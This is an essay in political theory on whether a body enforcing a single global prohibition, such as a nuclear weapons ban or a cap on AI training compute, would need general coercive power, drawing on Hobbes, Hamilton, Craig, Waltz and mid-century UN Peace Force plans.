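# Whether Enforcing a Single Global Prohibition Requires General Coercive Power

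## The argument and its four steps

A single prohibition is a worldwide ban on one kind of thing or activity, such as possessing nuclear weapons or training AI systems beyond a certain size. People who propose such bans usually also propose a body to enforce them, which may command its own forces or only coordinate the governments that have them. General coercive power is the ability to compel states or people on any matter the holder chooses. Political theorists, and lately AI policy researchers, disagree about whether a body could enforce one ban and nothing else without acquiring that broader power.

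Suppose the body's charter lets it stop anyone from making nuclear weapons but forbids it to tax, settle borders or interfere with governments. A large state that signed the charter then builds a bomb, bars the inspectors and calls up its reserves. If the body must be able to defeat that state to enforce the ban, it could presumably defeat most other states too, and could use the same force just as easily to impose a border or a tax. If it doesn't need that ability, we need another explanation of how the ban would hold.

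This argument differs from the familiar case for world government, whose proponents want such a government. Thomas Hobbes argued that people need a sovereign strong enough to make and enforce laws if they want safety from one another, and some writers have extended this reasoning to states with nuclear arms. *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987) calls this extension the "Nuclear World Government Argument". Advocates of a single prohibition may not want a world government, and the worry is that they would get one anyway.

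### What the enforcer has to control

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which in practice means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant then separates it from the spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear material in most of the world, measures this material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more.

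These figures allow for losses in manufacture and are not physical minimums. George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium, and that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted that figure. Fissile material comes only from large, costly plants, which makes it a choke point, meaning an input to the banned activity that is scarce, visible and made by few producers. Once it has been made, though, enough for a bomb would fit in a suitcase.

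Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, by running large amounts of data through it. The scale of training is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²² FLOP upwards. By its figures, two well-known models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

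The choke point in this case is specialised chips, since frontier training needs thousands of them. Scher and colleagues would allow nobody to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip sustains about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand would need less than a fortnight.

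Two things make the chips harder to police than one would expect from their price. First, the draft permits running existing models on the same chips, so an inspector who finds the chips still has to learn what they are being used for. Second, the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut it about threefold each year. If that continued, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and would drop from the prohibited range to the edge of the unmonitored one. They therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well.

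### The tasks of enforcement

The first step is to detect a violation, through verification methods such as declarations by the parties, inspections, sensors and intelligence. Checking a declared site takes access and careful accounting, while finding an undeclared one takes something closer to espionage. For AI chips, Scher and colleagues list supply-chain records, monitoring of power consumption, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and national intelligence agencies. Moore explains that the IAEA sets the interval between inspections so that nobody can divert a significant quantity of nuclear material before the next one, because detecting a violation after the bomb is built does little good. A breakout is an open or secret dash to do the banned thing before others can stop it, and the less time it would take, the more closely the enforcer has to watch.

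Someone then has to judge whether the evidence shows a violation. A company may insist that its chips only serve customers, and a government may insist that its enriched uranium is reactor fuel. The judge doesn't need soldiers to make this decision, but the decision determines when soldiers may be sent in. A judge who can define "training" or "weapons research" can also widen the ban without anyone amending it. It therefore matters a great deal who judges, whose evidence they use, and whether the accused has a vote.

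The response to a violation can begin with publicity, the loss of trade or technology, and sanctions before moving to force. A trafficker may give in at the first arrest and a small state at the first embargo. Discovery may be most of what it takes to stop a hidden programme, since secrecy protected it. However, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones.

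The last task is to keep responding when the violator resists. The violator may expel the inspectors, outlast the embargo, or shoot back or threaten to. The enforcer must then escalate or stop, and other would-be violators will see where it stops. Winning a fight may not be enough, since somebody still has to occupy the plant, remove the material and keep the engineers from starting again. Nearly all the pressure to build large forces comes from this task, because an enforcer that never faced determined resistance could make do with inspectors, lawyers and a budget.

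### Four premises

The argument that enforcing one ban requires general coercive power, and ends in its exercise, has four premises.

1. Superiority: the enforcer must be able to overcome any violator, the strongest state included.
2. Means: overcoming any violator takes intelligence services, police and armed force.
3. Conversion: those means work for ends other than the ban.
4. Use: whoever holds them will put them to those other ends.

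The superiority, means and conversion premises together imply that the enforcer has general coercive power, because that power is an ability and need not involve any misconduct. The use premise adds that the enforcer exercises this power in practice. A person can accept the first three premises, reject the use premise, and tolerate an enforcer that could dictate to every government but does not do so.

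The historian Campbell Craig gives the plainest statement of the superiority step, that the enforcer must be able to defeat every violator, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*. He holds that a world government without a monopoly of war-making weapons could not coerce existing states, and that a clash between it and a nuclear power would eventually bring war or the government's collapse. A monopoly is more than superiority, but with nuclear weapons the two are nearly the same, since a state with a few hidden missiles can deter a much bigger army. Someone who rejects this step must claim that a ban can hold without such superiority, for instance because violators would lose more than they gained, or because delaying them is enough. That reply is weaker the more damage one successful violation would do. The world might survive one more nuclear-armed state, but if Scher and colleagues are right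 that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, a ban on superintelligence could not be allowed to fail even once.

Someone can accept the superiority step and still reject the means step. If production of the banned thing depends on a few factories, controlling them might defeat a violator that no army could safely invade. According to Craig, the political theorist Daniel Deudney offers a more general reason, which is that a world government has no foreign enemies and so can do without the apparatus that ordinary states build against them. Craig answers that nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and that a body responsible for finding every one of them would struggle to avoid developing the powers of a state.

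Conversion is a matter of degree, and one can dispute it tool by tool. A satellite that can spot a hidden enrichment plant can also follow troop movements, and informants in a laboratory will learn about more than physics. But a seal on a reactor hatch shows only whether somebody has opened the hatch. Someone who denies conversion accepts that the enforcer needs strong means and claims that its designers can choose tools like the seal, or build a force too scattered or specialised to conquer anybody.

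The use premise concerns what the people in charge will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), the international politics theorist Kenneth Waltz held that a world government would pursue its own organisational interests at the expense of the interests and freedom of states. One can accept that the enforcer's army would be able to seize power but deny that it will, because its command is divided, outsiders control its budget, or it obeys the courts. The word "will" is probably too strong for any premise about future officials, but a critic does not need it. If a global tyranny would leave nobody outside to overthrow it, a modest chance of one may be enough of an objection, and that chance should then be compared with the chance of disaster without a ban.

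### Authority and capability

An enforcement body's authority is what it is permitted to do, and its capability is what it has the means to do. A charter can limit authority by confining inspectors to reactors and soldiers to raids on weapons plants, and by requiring a vote before either acts. These limits do not reduce the body's capability, which depends on its troops, aircraft, informants and money. Everyone in the dispute can agree to write narrow authority into the charter, but they disagree about whether the limits would hold when the body's capability is large.

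National experience can't settle the point on its own. Many states keep armies that could overthrow the government and don't, which is some evidence that limits on authority can work. But those armies also face other states' armies, depend on civilians for their pay and often have rival services. A world enforcer strong enough to overcome any violator would by definition have no equally strong rival.

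Proposals differ in whether they limit authority or capability. Scher and colleagues list narrowly scoped authority, transparency and multilateral controls among the safeguards against domestic abuse of their proposed agreement. Deudney wants to limit capability, so that the world order has no means of repression to misuse.

Definitions of a world state also differ on this point. Wendt's *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) defines it as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. This chiefly concerns who may use force, so Wendt allows, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that such a state need not abolish national armies or raise a single UN army. Craig's monopoly covers the weapons themselves. An enforcer could meet Wendt's definition and still face a member state with the bombs to defy it, a situation Craig thinks unworkable.

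### Three positions

One camp accepts superiority, means and conversion, and concludes that the enforcing body must become a Weberian world state, a world authority with a legitimate monopoly of war-making force. The term comes from Max Weber's definition of the state. Members of this camp disagree about use. Craig sees tyranny as a serious danger but thinks it better to build the state and look for ways to restrain it than to rely on arrangements that cannot work. Others accept the use premise too and oppose such a state. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, describes this split among people who agree that nuclear weapons require a new world order. Some call for a world state, while others reject one because they expect it to decay into a despotism that nobody could check.

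Defenders of limited authority accept superiority and most of the means premise. They want a central body with its own powers or forces, but they deny conversion, use, or both, because they think charter and structure can confine that body to one task. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes a division of this kind, in which a world government with central law enforcement has the last word in some areas and states keep it in others. Deudney is harder to place. He prefers what he calls a negarchy, an order of mutual restraint that is neither anarchy nor hierarchy, and he disputes the means premise because he thinks the common institutions can work without a state's instruments of force.

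Advocates of dispersed enforcement, such as Scher and colleagues, reject the superiority step, at least as a requirement on any central body. States would enforce a common rule with the intelligence services and armed forces they already have, alone or in coalition, and the centre would do little more than set standards and coordinate. On this view, the conversion and use steps may well be true of national armies, but they are true already, and the ban creates no new holder of power to worry about. However, the ban can be no stronger than the willingness of powerful states to enforce it, including against each other.

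## The case that the enforcer must become a state

### Ends and means

The idea that an enforcer's task determines its powers is much older than nuclear weapons. In the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes considers people who set up a sovereign to keep peace among them and defend them against outsiders. He argues that "whosoever has right to the End, has right to the Means", so the sovereign must also judge what threatens peace and defence and how to respond. From this he derives the power to command the army, raise money, decide legal disputes, appoint ministers, and examine books before publication. He includes books because people act on their opinions, so a sovereign who has to prevent civil war must consider which doctrines might start one. Scher and colleagues similarly propose restricting research on algorithms so that a limit on training compute stays effective.

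Hobbes also argues that a sovereign's main powers are useless without each other. A sovereign who hands over the army gains nothing by keeping the courts, since nobody will carry out their judgments, and a sovereign who cannot raise money cannot keep an army. But Hobbes allows that a sovereign can give away some other powers, such as the right to coin money or the right of first purchase in markets, and still protect the subjects.

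A Hobbesian enforcer of one ban could therefore leave a good deal of government to others. It would still have to judge violations, command force and raise revenue. Hobbes writes that whoever commands the army is sovereign without any further appointment, so on his view commanding force is enough to make the enforcer sovereign. He states this step in a single clause and does not defend it.

Hobbes was thinking of a sovereign with very broad ends. His principle also applies to a body with a single end, but it then grants only the means that end requires, so we need to know how much power enforcing a ban requires. Hamilton (1787) gives a reason to think nobody can fix the amount beforehand. Defending the proposed United States Constitution in *The Federalist 23*, he argues that the powers to raise, direct and pay for armies and fleets should have no limit, because nobody can foresee the emergencies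 a nation will face or the means it will need to meet them.

Hamilton allows one exception to his argument, for dangers that can be shown to be "reducible within certain determinate limits". This seems to help defenders of a single prohibition, since a ban on making nuclear weapons is about as determinate as a public task can be. Inspectors can check for a specific quantity of material, such as 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

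However, defining the banned act does not limit the resistance the enforcer will meet. The same 25 kilograms might be in a criminal gang's garage or under a mountain in a country with a million soldiers. The charter's drafters can't know who will commit the offence or how many allies the offender will have. Hamilton's exception therefore applies much better to detecting and judging violations than to the last task of enforcement, continuing to respond when the violator fights back.

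Hamilton's second argument comes from experience under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that preceded the Constitution. The states had a binding duty to supply the men and money Congress demanded, but they did not do so reliably. Hamilton concludes that the Union must make laws for individual citizens rather than for states as collective bodies, and that it must raise its own troops and taxes. A world body that asks governments for soldiers, funds and arrests is in roughly the position of that Congress. On this argument, it would need police powers inside every country and an income that no government could cut off.

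But Hamilton thought a government could have unlimited means for a limited set of tasks. He wanted a compound government in which the Union handled defence and commerce while the states kept justice between their own citizens, each with full authority over its own responsibilities. His safeguard was the government's internal structure, and he held that people should reject any plan whose structure made it unsafe to trust with the necessary powers. If no safe structure was possible for so large a country, they should settle for several smaller confederacies. He called it absurd to give a government the task and withhold the means. He thus argues at length for the means step but leaves the use step to depend on constitutional design.

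### The monopoly of force

The modern version of this position focuses on nuclear weapons. Craig adopts Wendt's definition of a world state. Such a state has a monopoly of force that its subjects regard as legitimate, is sovereign, meaning it can make and enforce law over all of them, and can act as a single agent. Craig sets most of the political questions aside and concentrates on the monopoly and everyone's acceptance of it, because he thinks the other characteristics will not last without them.

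Craig's argument starts from the goal of ending the danger of nuclear war for good. An authority without the monopoly must either give way to a nuclear-armed member that defies it or risk war. If it gives way, according to his earlier essay *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), it loses authority and legitimacy, and international politics reverts to the old state system. The essay gives the example of the European Union, which had gone a long way towards common government but could not stop Britain, a member, from taking part in the Iraq war.

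Governments can see this coming, so the problem arises before the authority exists. No nuclear state will give up its weapons unless it is sure that its rivals have done so too. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff already thought that a 99 per cent guarantee would not be enough. Craig infers that only an authority able to find every weapon and disarm every holder could give states the assurance they need to disarm. The enforcer's superiority then both defeats violators and gives the other states a reason to comply.

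Craig accepts that the resulting state could be relatively weak. Wendt's version, for instance, need not be very centralised or hierarchical, and could leave local cultures and politics alone so long as it prevented states from going to war. But Craig thinks even the weakest form must take possession of all existing nuclear weapons and have enough power to stop any group below the level of the state from building new ones. Hamilton's point about individuals also applies to the second requirement, because an authority that dealt only with governments could not meet it.

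Craig says that the state must take possession of all nuclear weapons, but then restates the requirement as a monopoly of "war-making weaponry", which is a much larger category. Morgenthau's formula, which Craig quotes, is narrower and mentions only the most destructive instruments of violence. An enforcer with only nuclear weapons could destroy a capital, but nobody would believe a threat to do so over one hidden centrifuge hall. To seize the hall, it would need aircraft and troops able to get past the national army, and a stronger army would require a larger force. Craig's restatement is hasty, but his position can survive it, because the enforcer must either outmatch national armies or disarm them.

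Craig's case also depends partly on a broad mandate. He points out that under an incomplete liberal order that left China and Russia with their arsenals, China could deny its citizens basic rights and Russia could invade the Baltic states, and the world government would have to acquiesce or go to war. A body that enforced only a ban on nuclear weapons would have no duty to act in either case unless someone built a bomb.

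In *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*, Pavković (2015) argues that a state that has disarmed under a nuclear ban may rationally choose to rearm if it faces defeat and occupation in a conventional war, and that threats may not deter it because it already expects the worst. A ban that leaves conventional war in place cannot remove this motive. To remove it, the enforcer would have to protect its members from invasion, which means judging border disputes and being able to stop armies. Pavković suggests that Wendt's world state may be an attempt to do this.

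This seems to be the best argument that a narrow task will not stay narrow, because it doesn't depend on officials being ambitious. It applies less well to bans on things states don't need to survive. A country facing conquest gains little from breaking a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. A ban on advanced AI is closer to the nuclear case if governments think the banned systems would win wars.

Under an AI ban, unlike a nuclear ban, the banned object is not the violator's main means of resistance. Seizing every nuclear weapon would disarm the enforcer's most dangerous opponents, but seizing every large stock of AI chips would leave their missiles in place. If the strongest violator of an AI ban is a nuclear power, the enforcer would need a second, harder disarmament, outside the scope of the ban, to gain superiority. This strengthens the argument that the enforcer must become a state, but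 also makes it less likely that anyone could set up such an enforcer.

One proposal avoids these demands by giving up superiority. Pavković describes the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's plan for a Global Safety Authority, modelled on national law-enforcement agencies and meant mainly to protect people from nuclear attack and terrorism. It could kill to destroy the nuclear weapons of states that refused to submit, but Etzioni exempts Russia, the United States and possibly other powerful states on pragmatic grounds. The authority would need less strength than a world state, but it could not enforce a ban on everyone. Craig would regard this incomplete nuclear order as no order at all.

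### Does the conclusion follow?

The Nuclear World Government Argument in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* depends on nuclear-armed states being like individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (Sætra, 2022) defends the idea that Hobbes's reasoning leads to world government.

Hobbes did not extend his argument for a common power to relations between states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that the lack of a common power does less harm among states than among individuals, because states uphold the industry of their subjects, who can farm, trade and build while their rulers distrust each other. He also thought that leagues between states were lawful and useful for as long as they lasted. The nuclear version of the argument works only if the bomb has made the lack of a common power as harmful among states as it is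 among individuals.

Nuclear weapons have removed part of the difference between states and the individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. A government can no longer protect its people from a determined nuclear attack, and a weak state with a few missiles can ruin a strong one, much as Hobbes thought the weakest person could kill the strongest. But Hobbes's individuals are always miserable, whereas nuclear-armed states have mostly left each other's territory alone. Waltz even argued that a world full of nuclear-armed states would see no war, because they would all fear destruction. Individuals have no deterrent as reliable against a neighbour who might kill them in their sleep.

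World-state advocates answer that deterrence has to work forever. The cumulative arithmetic supports them to some extent. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5 per cent a year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one war in a century would be about 39 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year it would be about 10 per cent. Nobody knows the true annual chance. A world state's risks would also accumulate, because it would run some risk of tyranny or civil war each year for as long as it existed, so the long-run danger of the present system does not show that a world state would be safer.

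How the sovereign comes into being is also a problem. Hobbes's sovereign can use the combined strength of many people against one resister, who cannot destroy the rest. A new world state would face members that could destroy it. It could begin only if all the nuclear powers agreed. Craig accepts this, and he thinks it would take political compromise among the large nuclear powers, driven by a shared recognition that the present system threatens them all. But powers that could agree to end their rivalry this way might also be able to agree on a ban and keep it without a world state. The argument that a state is necessary is strongest when the powers distrust each other, which is also when they are least likely to create one.

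The Hobbesian argument is also that people need a sovereign to be safe from each other's violence in general, and a single prohibition is meant to provide much less safety than that. A treaty that stopped the spread of a weapon for fifty years and then failed once might still have been worth having. The superiority step follows from Hobbes only if a single failure of the ban would be intolerable. Craig believes this about nuclear weapons, since he wants a solution that is reliable and durable.

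### A world state as the price of safety

Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school of international relations, reached this conclusion reluctantly. In 1947 he described a world state as a potential "totalitarian monster". In 1957, as Craig recounts, he told a US Senate subcommittee that effective general disarmament would amount to establishing a world government. By about 1960, after the development of thermonuclear bombs and long-range missiles, he thought the danger called for merging all national sovereignties into one state.

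Morgenthau did not campaign for a world state because he thought the United States and the Soviet Union would never accept an authority stronger than themselves until they had settled their contest for power. The only other routes he saw were for the West to disarm alone or to conquer the Soviet Union, and he rejected both. But according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued that war against the Soviet Union was the only way to get the global government he believed nuclear weapons had made necessary. His argument shows a danger in the superiority step, since someone convinced that only a world state can save humanity may accept terrible harm to get one.

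Wendt is more confident, and expects a world state to develop because peoples and nations will find that they cannot get secure recognition from others without one. Pavković explains that Wendt's state would treat any territory's attempt to recover its right to wage war as a crime, and would suppress it with its own forces or contracted national armies. Wendt acknowledges that suppression would bring only temporary security. In the longer run, he relies on a shared identity among the world's citizens, which would leave them with no foreign enemy to secede from.

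Pavković doubts that this would be enough. People who shared a world identity could still disagree deeply about other things, such as whether to keep dying patients on life support. If such a disagreement disrupted revenue collection, the state might use force against the group that most threatened its functioning, and that group might fight back. The example bears on the use step because the officials use the enforcement machinery to keep their own institution funded, without seizing power or betraying their charter. They would need that funding for any task, including a ban.

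Craig leaves open how the enforcer would use its power, and quotes Morgenthau on how hard it would be to transfer atomic power to a common institution without creating a universal tyranny. In his 2008 essay, he took some reassurance from Deudney's point that a world government would have no foreign enemies, since governments have often used foreign threats to justify conscription, martial law and heavy taxation.

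Craig's later argument weakens that reassurance. If bombs are small and easy to hide, and a single one would be a mortal threat to the world state, its officials could cite a possible hidden bomb whenever they wanted a wider search or a larger budget. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that no bomb was there. An enforcer of an AI ban could make the same claim about hidden chips. Craig argues carefully for superiority and asks, more or less rhetorically, how an enforcer could avoid acquiring substantial state powers. He hardly discusses whether those powers would work for other purposes, presumably because he already wants to create a government.

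### A cure worse than the disease

The best-known objection to a world state is Kant's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he feared that a universal monarchy would crush freedom, and that its despotism would finally collapse into anarchy because laws lose their force as a government extends its range. A world state could therefore be too strong for its subjects to escape and too weak to govern them properly. Craig replied in 2008 that Kant wrote when war could not destroy humanity, so the alternative to a world state was less dangerous then than it is now. This is a fair reply, but the greater danger of having no world state does not reduce the risk of having one.

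The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr attacked the means step in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949), where he argued that governments arise from existing communities and have only a limited ability to create them. Police power works when most people already accept the order it protects. Niebuhr compared it to an arm, which cannot hold together a body that has come apart.

If he is right, intelligence, police and armed force are not enough to stop a determined violator, because much of the world may side with the violator. More force would not solve this and might make it worse. An advocate of a ban could answer that people who disagree about nearly everything can still agree that nobody should build a certain weapon. That is plausible for the rule itself, but less so once enforcement means foreign soldiers entering a particular country, when older loyalties come into play.

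Around 1960, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Niebuhr joined Morgenthau in concluding that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, although he is often cited only as an opponent of one. Neither could say how to get one. A person can consistently believe both that only a world state would remove the danger and that the world cannot support one.

Waltz argues in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states cannot hand the management of their affairs to a central agency unless it can protect them. The more powerful the states are, and the more they threaten each other, the more power the agency must have. But the more powerful the agency becomes, the more incentive each state has to fight for control of it. The prospect of world government would therefore give states reason to prepare for a world civil war.

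In Waltz's argument, the institution's superiority causes the trouble, because member governments compete to control an institution that could defeat any of them. This does damage even if nobody at the centre misbehaves. Limiting the institution to enforcing one ban would not end the competition unless governments believed the limit would hold whoever took over. The argument depends on the conversion step, because governments would not fight over an instrument that was useless for anything else, but Waltz mostly assumes that step. He does argue for a version of the use step, and he locates the risk in rival governments as well as in the agency's own staff.

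The political theorist Luis Cabrera, whose work Pavković discusses, suggests that attempts to secede, or to defect from nuclear control agreements, would push global institutions towards concentrated hierarchy, and that this is especially likely if the institutions are built quickly and mainly to control security threats. An institution created in alarm to enforce a single prohibition would closely fit that description. A general world government might develop courts, parties and habits of compromise over several decades, whereas a body created in a few years to stop one danger would begin with inspectors and soldiers. This is a reason to doubt that a narrow enforcer would automatically be safer.

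### The objection in the debate about AI

Peter Thiel, the technology investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, has revived the second conclusion in religious terms. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he said the default political answer to catastrophic risks is one-world government, such as a United Nations with real power over nuclear weapons or a world authority that watches every computer to make sure nobody builds dangerous AI. Thiel suggested that the Antichrist, the final tyrant of Christian prophecy, would take power by constantly talking about Armageddon.

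Thiel assumes the superiority, means and conversion steps, and adds an account of how people would come to accept the result. Craig hopes that a common fear of extinction will bring the great powers to compromise. Thiel also expects fear to work, but regards that as the danger. His argument gives people a reason to look hard at anyone who claims emergency powers to prevent a catastrophe, but it does not establish whether the catastrophe is real or whether a ban could hold with less than a world government.

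Douthat suggested to Thiel that the surveillance and military technology he invests in could serve such a ruler. Thiel replied that he did not think he was doing that. The challenge is relevant to the conversion step because governments and companies already build, for other reasons, most of the tools a world body would need to watch every data centre. A would-be tyrant might be able to get them without an AI treaty.

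The United States government has raised a different objection. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The UN General Assembly had recently created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, neither of which has inspectors or any power to compel a state. Kratsios appealed to the independence and sovereignty of nations and did not claim that these bodies would grow into a world state. His objection therefore does not depend on any of the four steps, and it applies even to an international authority with no soldiers.

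A day earlier President Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and would develop an AI verification system to do so. His government therefore objected to a central body with authority over the United States, not to worldwide prohibitions as such or to enforcing them across borders.

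## The case for a central force confined to one task

In September 1961 the United States government proposed to the UN General Assembly a much stronger central body than the ones it now rejects. The proposal was part of a programme for general and complete disarmament, the usual name for the plans of about 1959 to 1964 to abolish all national armed forces except those that keep internal order. The State Department's *Freedom From War* (1961) describes how a UN Peace Force would grow as national armies shrank, until no state could challenge it. Such a force meets the superiority requirement by design, so its supporters had to explain what would stop it from being used for other tasks.

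### A force that grows as armies shrink

The programme has three stages. During Stage I the United States and the Soviet Union would each cut their armed forces to 2.1 million men, and no other military power could have more. Governments would move surplus weapons into depots supervised by a new International Disarmament Organization, and would stop making fissile material for bombs. During Stage II they would make deeper cuts, reduce nuclear stocks to an agreed minimum and set up the Peace Force. By the end of Stage III they would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order, supply an agreed number of soldiers to the Peace Force, and make weapons only for that force and their own police. Each new stage could start only after inspectors had verified that governments had carried out the measures of the previous one.

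The Peace Force would be superior mainly because everyone else would be weak. An enforcer would need an army on the same scale to defeat the American or Soviet army of 1961, but a few divisions might be enough to defeat policemen with rifles. The programme would also weaken the motive that Pavković sees for breaking a nuclear ban, because no state would have an army with which to invade its neighbours.

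This plan requires a much wider ban, covering nearly every weapon a state owns. The Peace Force would have to deter or suppress any threat or use of force that broke the principles of the UN, not only catch people who build bombs. If an outside power secretly armed rebels in a small country, or a government fell and its police split into rival militias, the commanders would have to decide whether to act even though no army had crossed a border. A ban on nuclear weapons alone would spare them most of these decisions, but they would then face full-sized national armies. It is therefore hard to design an enforcer with both a small army and a narrow mandate.

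The programme contains little to restrain the force. Governments would agree on the types and quantities of its weapons, which would limit its capability, but any quantity sufficient to defeat the world's police forces would also be sufficient for most other purposes. The programme would clear national arsenals of all arms "other than those required for a United Nations Peace Force" and for internal order, which leaves open whether the force would have nuclear weapons.

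Max Lerner and John Strachey, both advocates of nuclear disarmament, proposed a world nuclear force to police the disarmed world. Paul Kecskemeti of the RAND Corporation attacked their proposals in the magazine *Commentary*. *A Reply to Mr. Waskow* (Kecskemeti, 1963) continued the dispute, apparently in answer to criticism from the peace researcher Arthur Waskow. A force with the world's only nuclear weapons would have the monopoly that Craig asks for, and no state could answer its threats in kind, whatever the threats were about.

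In 1962 the United States took a fuller version of its plan to the disarmament conference in Geneva. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (*American Political Science Review*, 1965) concludes from the treaty outline that monitoring would continue after disarmament was complete. Governments would have to announce major movements by the forces they kept for internal order, and accept observation posts at ports, railway centres, river crossings and air bases. This is sensible, since a large enough police force could act as an army. But it means that a body created to prevent war between states would permanently watch the forces each government uses to control its own people.

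### Keeping the great powers out of command

Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, had already tried to design safeguards for such a force in *World Peace Through World Law*, first published in 1958. *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, an appreciation by the world federalist group WFM Canada, describes their plan as a carefully drafted series of amendments to the UN Charter. Clark and Sohn wanted universal disarmament and a world police that would be the only military force left.

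Their main safeguards are rules about nationality, which *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* lists and criticises. No state's nationals could make up more than 3 per cent of the force. Nationals of the twelve most populous states could not serve in the top command, and the force could have no bases in those states. The twelve were China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan, the United States, Brazil, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The main bases would be on easily defended islands and peninsulas. Sohn later suggested Trinidad, Madeira, Iceland, Malta, Cyprus, Zanzibar and Ceylon.

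Under the 3 per cent cap, the force would need recruits from at least thirty-four states, and the twelve largest states could together supply no more than 36 per cent of it. A majority would have to include nationals of at least seventeen states, so even the fifteen members that NATO had in 1960 could not supply one.

Sohn also proposed that a committee of five or seven people command the force, to avoid what he called "Caesar worship", the devotion of an army to a single commander. He preferred that all the members come from small nations, and wanted most of them to come from countries outside both Cold War blocs.

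These rules govern who can control the force, and they make it much harder for a great power to turn it into its own instrument. They don't limit what the force may do or, for the most part, what it can do, since an army with Danish generals is about as dangerous as one with Russian generals. The rules weaken the use step without removing it, because officers from small countries can also have ambitions, or can agree among themselves to protect the world from a threat the charter doesn't mention.

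The rule about bases may even make misuse harder to stop. A government can't seize a base thousands of miles away, but it also can't blockade that base if the force starts to overreach. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested stationing the force inside the larger industrial countries instead. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* finds his idea much more practical, since an actual world force would be central to politics. There it would be near both the factories it might have to seize and people who could obstruct it.

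It is also unclear what the soldiers would be loyal to. Henry Dicks, who wrote on the psychology of the international soldier, suggested the Gurkhas and the French Foreign Legion as models. According to the article, however, the Legion is thoroughly French, since its senior officers are French, its missions serve French policy, and most foreign recruits expect French nationality at the end. A world force could offer its soldiers few of these ties. Even with them, the French government disbanded its paratroop battalions in 1961 because it feared they would mutiny.

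A soldier who remains loyal to his own country may refuse to fight it, and Clark and Sohn's 3 per cent cap ensures that few soldiers would face that choice at any one time. But a soldier who feels no attachment to any country can be loyal only to his unit and his officers. The cap does nothing about this, and by mixing nationalities so thoroughly it may make such soldiers more common.

The article also points out that Sohn gives no evidence that committees can command armies. According to *The Philadelphian system* (1995), Deudney's study of the early American union, the framers of the US Constitution considered a shared command modelled on Rome's pair of consuls. They chose a single commander-in-chief because they took the Roman defeat at Cannae to show that an army in the field needs one. A committee would probably make the force slower and worse at fighting, which would benefit a determined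 violator as much as the force's potential victims.

### Who supplies the force

Anyone who can cut off an army's ammunition can challenge it. The State Department's programme lets governments make weapons for the Peace Force but doesn't specify who would control the factories. Some readers of a draft of *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* suggested that states might keep control of their military facilities, contracts and patents but use them only as agents of the world body, to equip its force. The article rejects this because an agent isn't autonomous. A government that could refuse to deliver spare parts could cripple the force, so the force would have to be able to override the refusal. The states would then have lost control over the part of their economies that matters for war.

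This extends the means step from soldiers to industry. It also supports the conversion step, because a body that can command aircraft plants in every country has leverage over those countries on any subject, even if its charter covers only bombs.

However, the argument shows only that no single state can be free to withhold supplies, since a violator would use that freedom. It doesn't show that the states must give up the power to withhold supplies collectively. The force could buy each important item from several countries, so that it could do without any one of them but not without most of them. It could then defeat a lone violator but would run out of supplies if it used force against its member states in general.

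An older plan applied the same principle to troops. Time's *Freedom From Attack* describes the world police force that the bridge expert Ely Culbertson proposed in the 1940s. The force would combine national contingents with a mobile corps drawn from the smaller nations and stationed at strategic bases. The corps would make up 22 per cent of the total, and the largest national contingent, the American one, would make up 20 per cent. The corps could presumably defeat the Americans on its own, or a group of aggressors with the help of other contingents. If the corps tried to take over, the national contingents would outnumber it by 78 to 22.

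This is the best limit on capability in the plans for a central force. The enforcer is strong only when most states support it, regardless of its commanders' virtue. But the limit depends on other states being willing to fight, which brings the design close to dispersed enforcement. The margin is also thin, since the United States and any ally with more than 2 per cent of the troops would outweigh the corps unless other states joined in.

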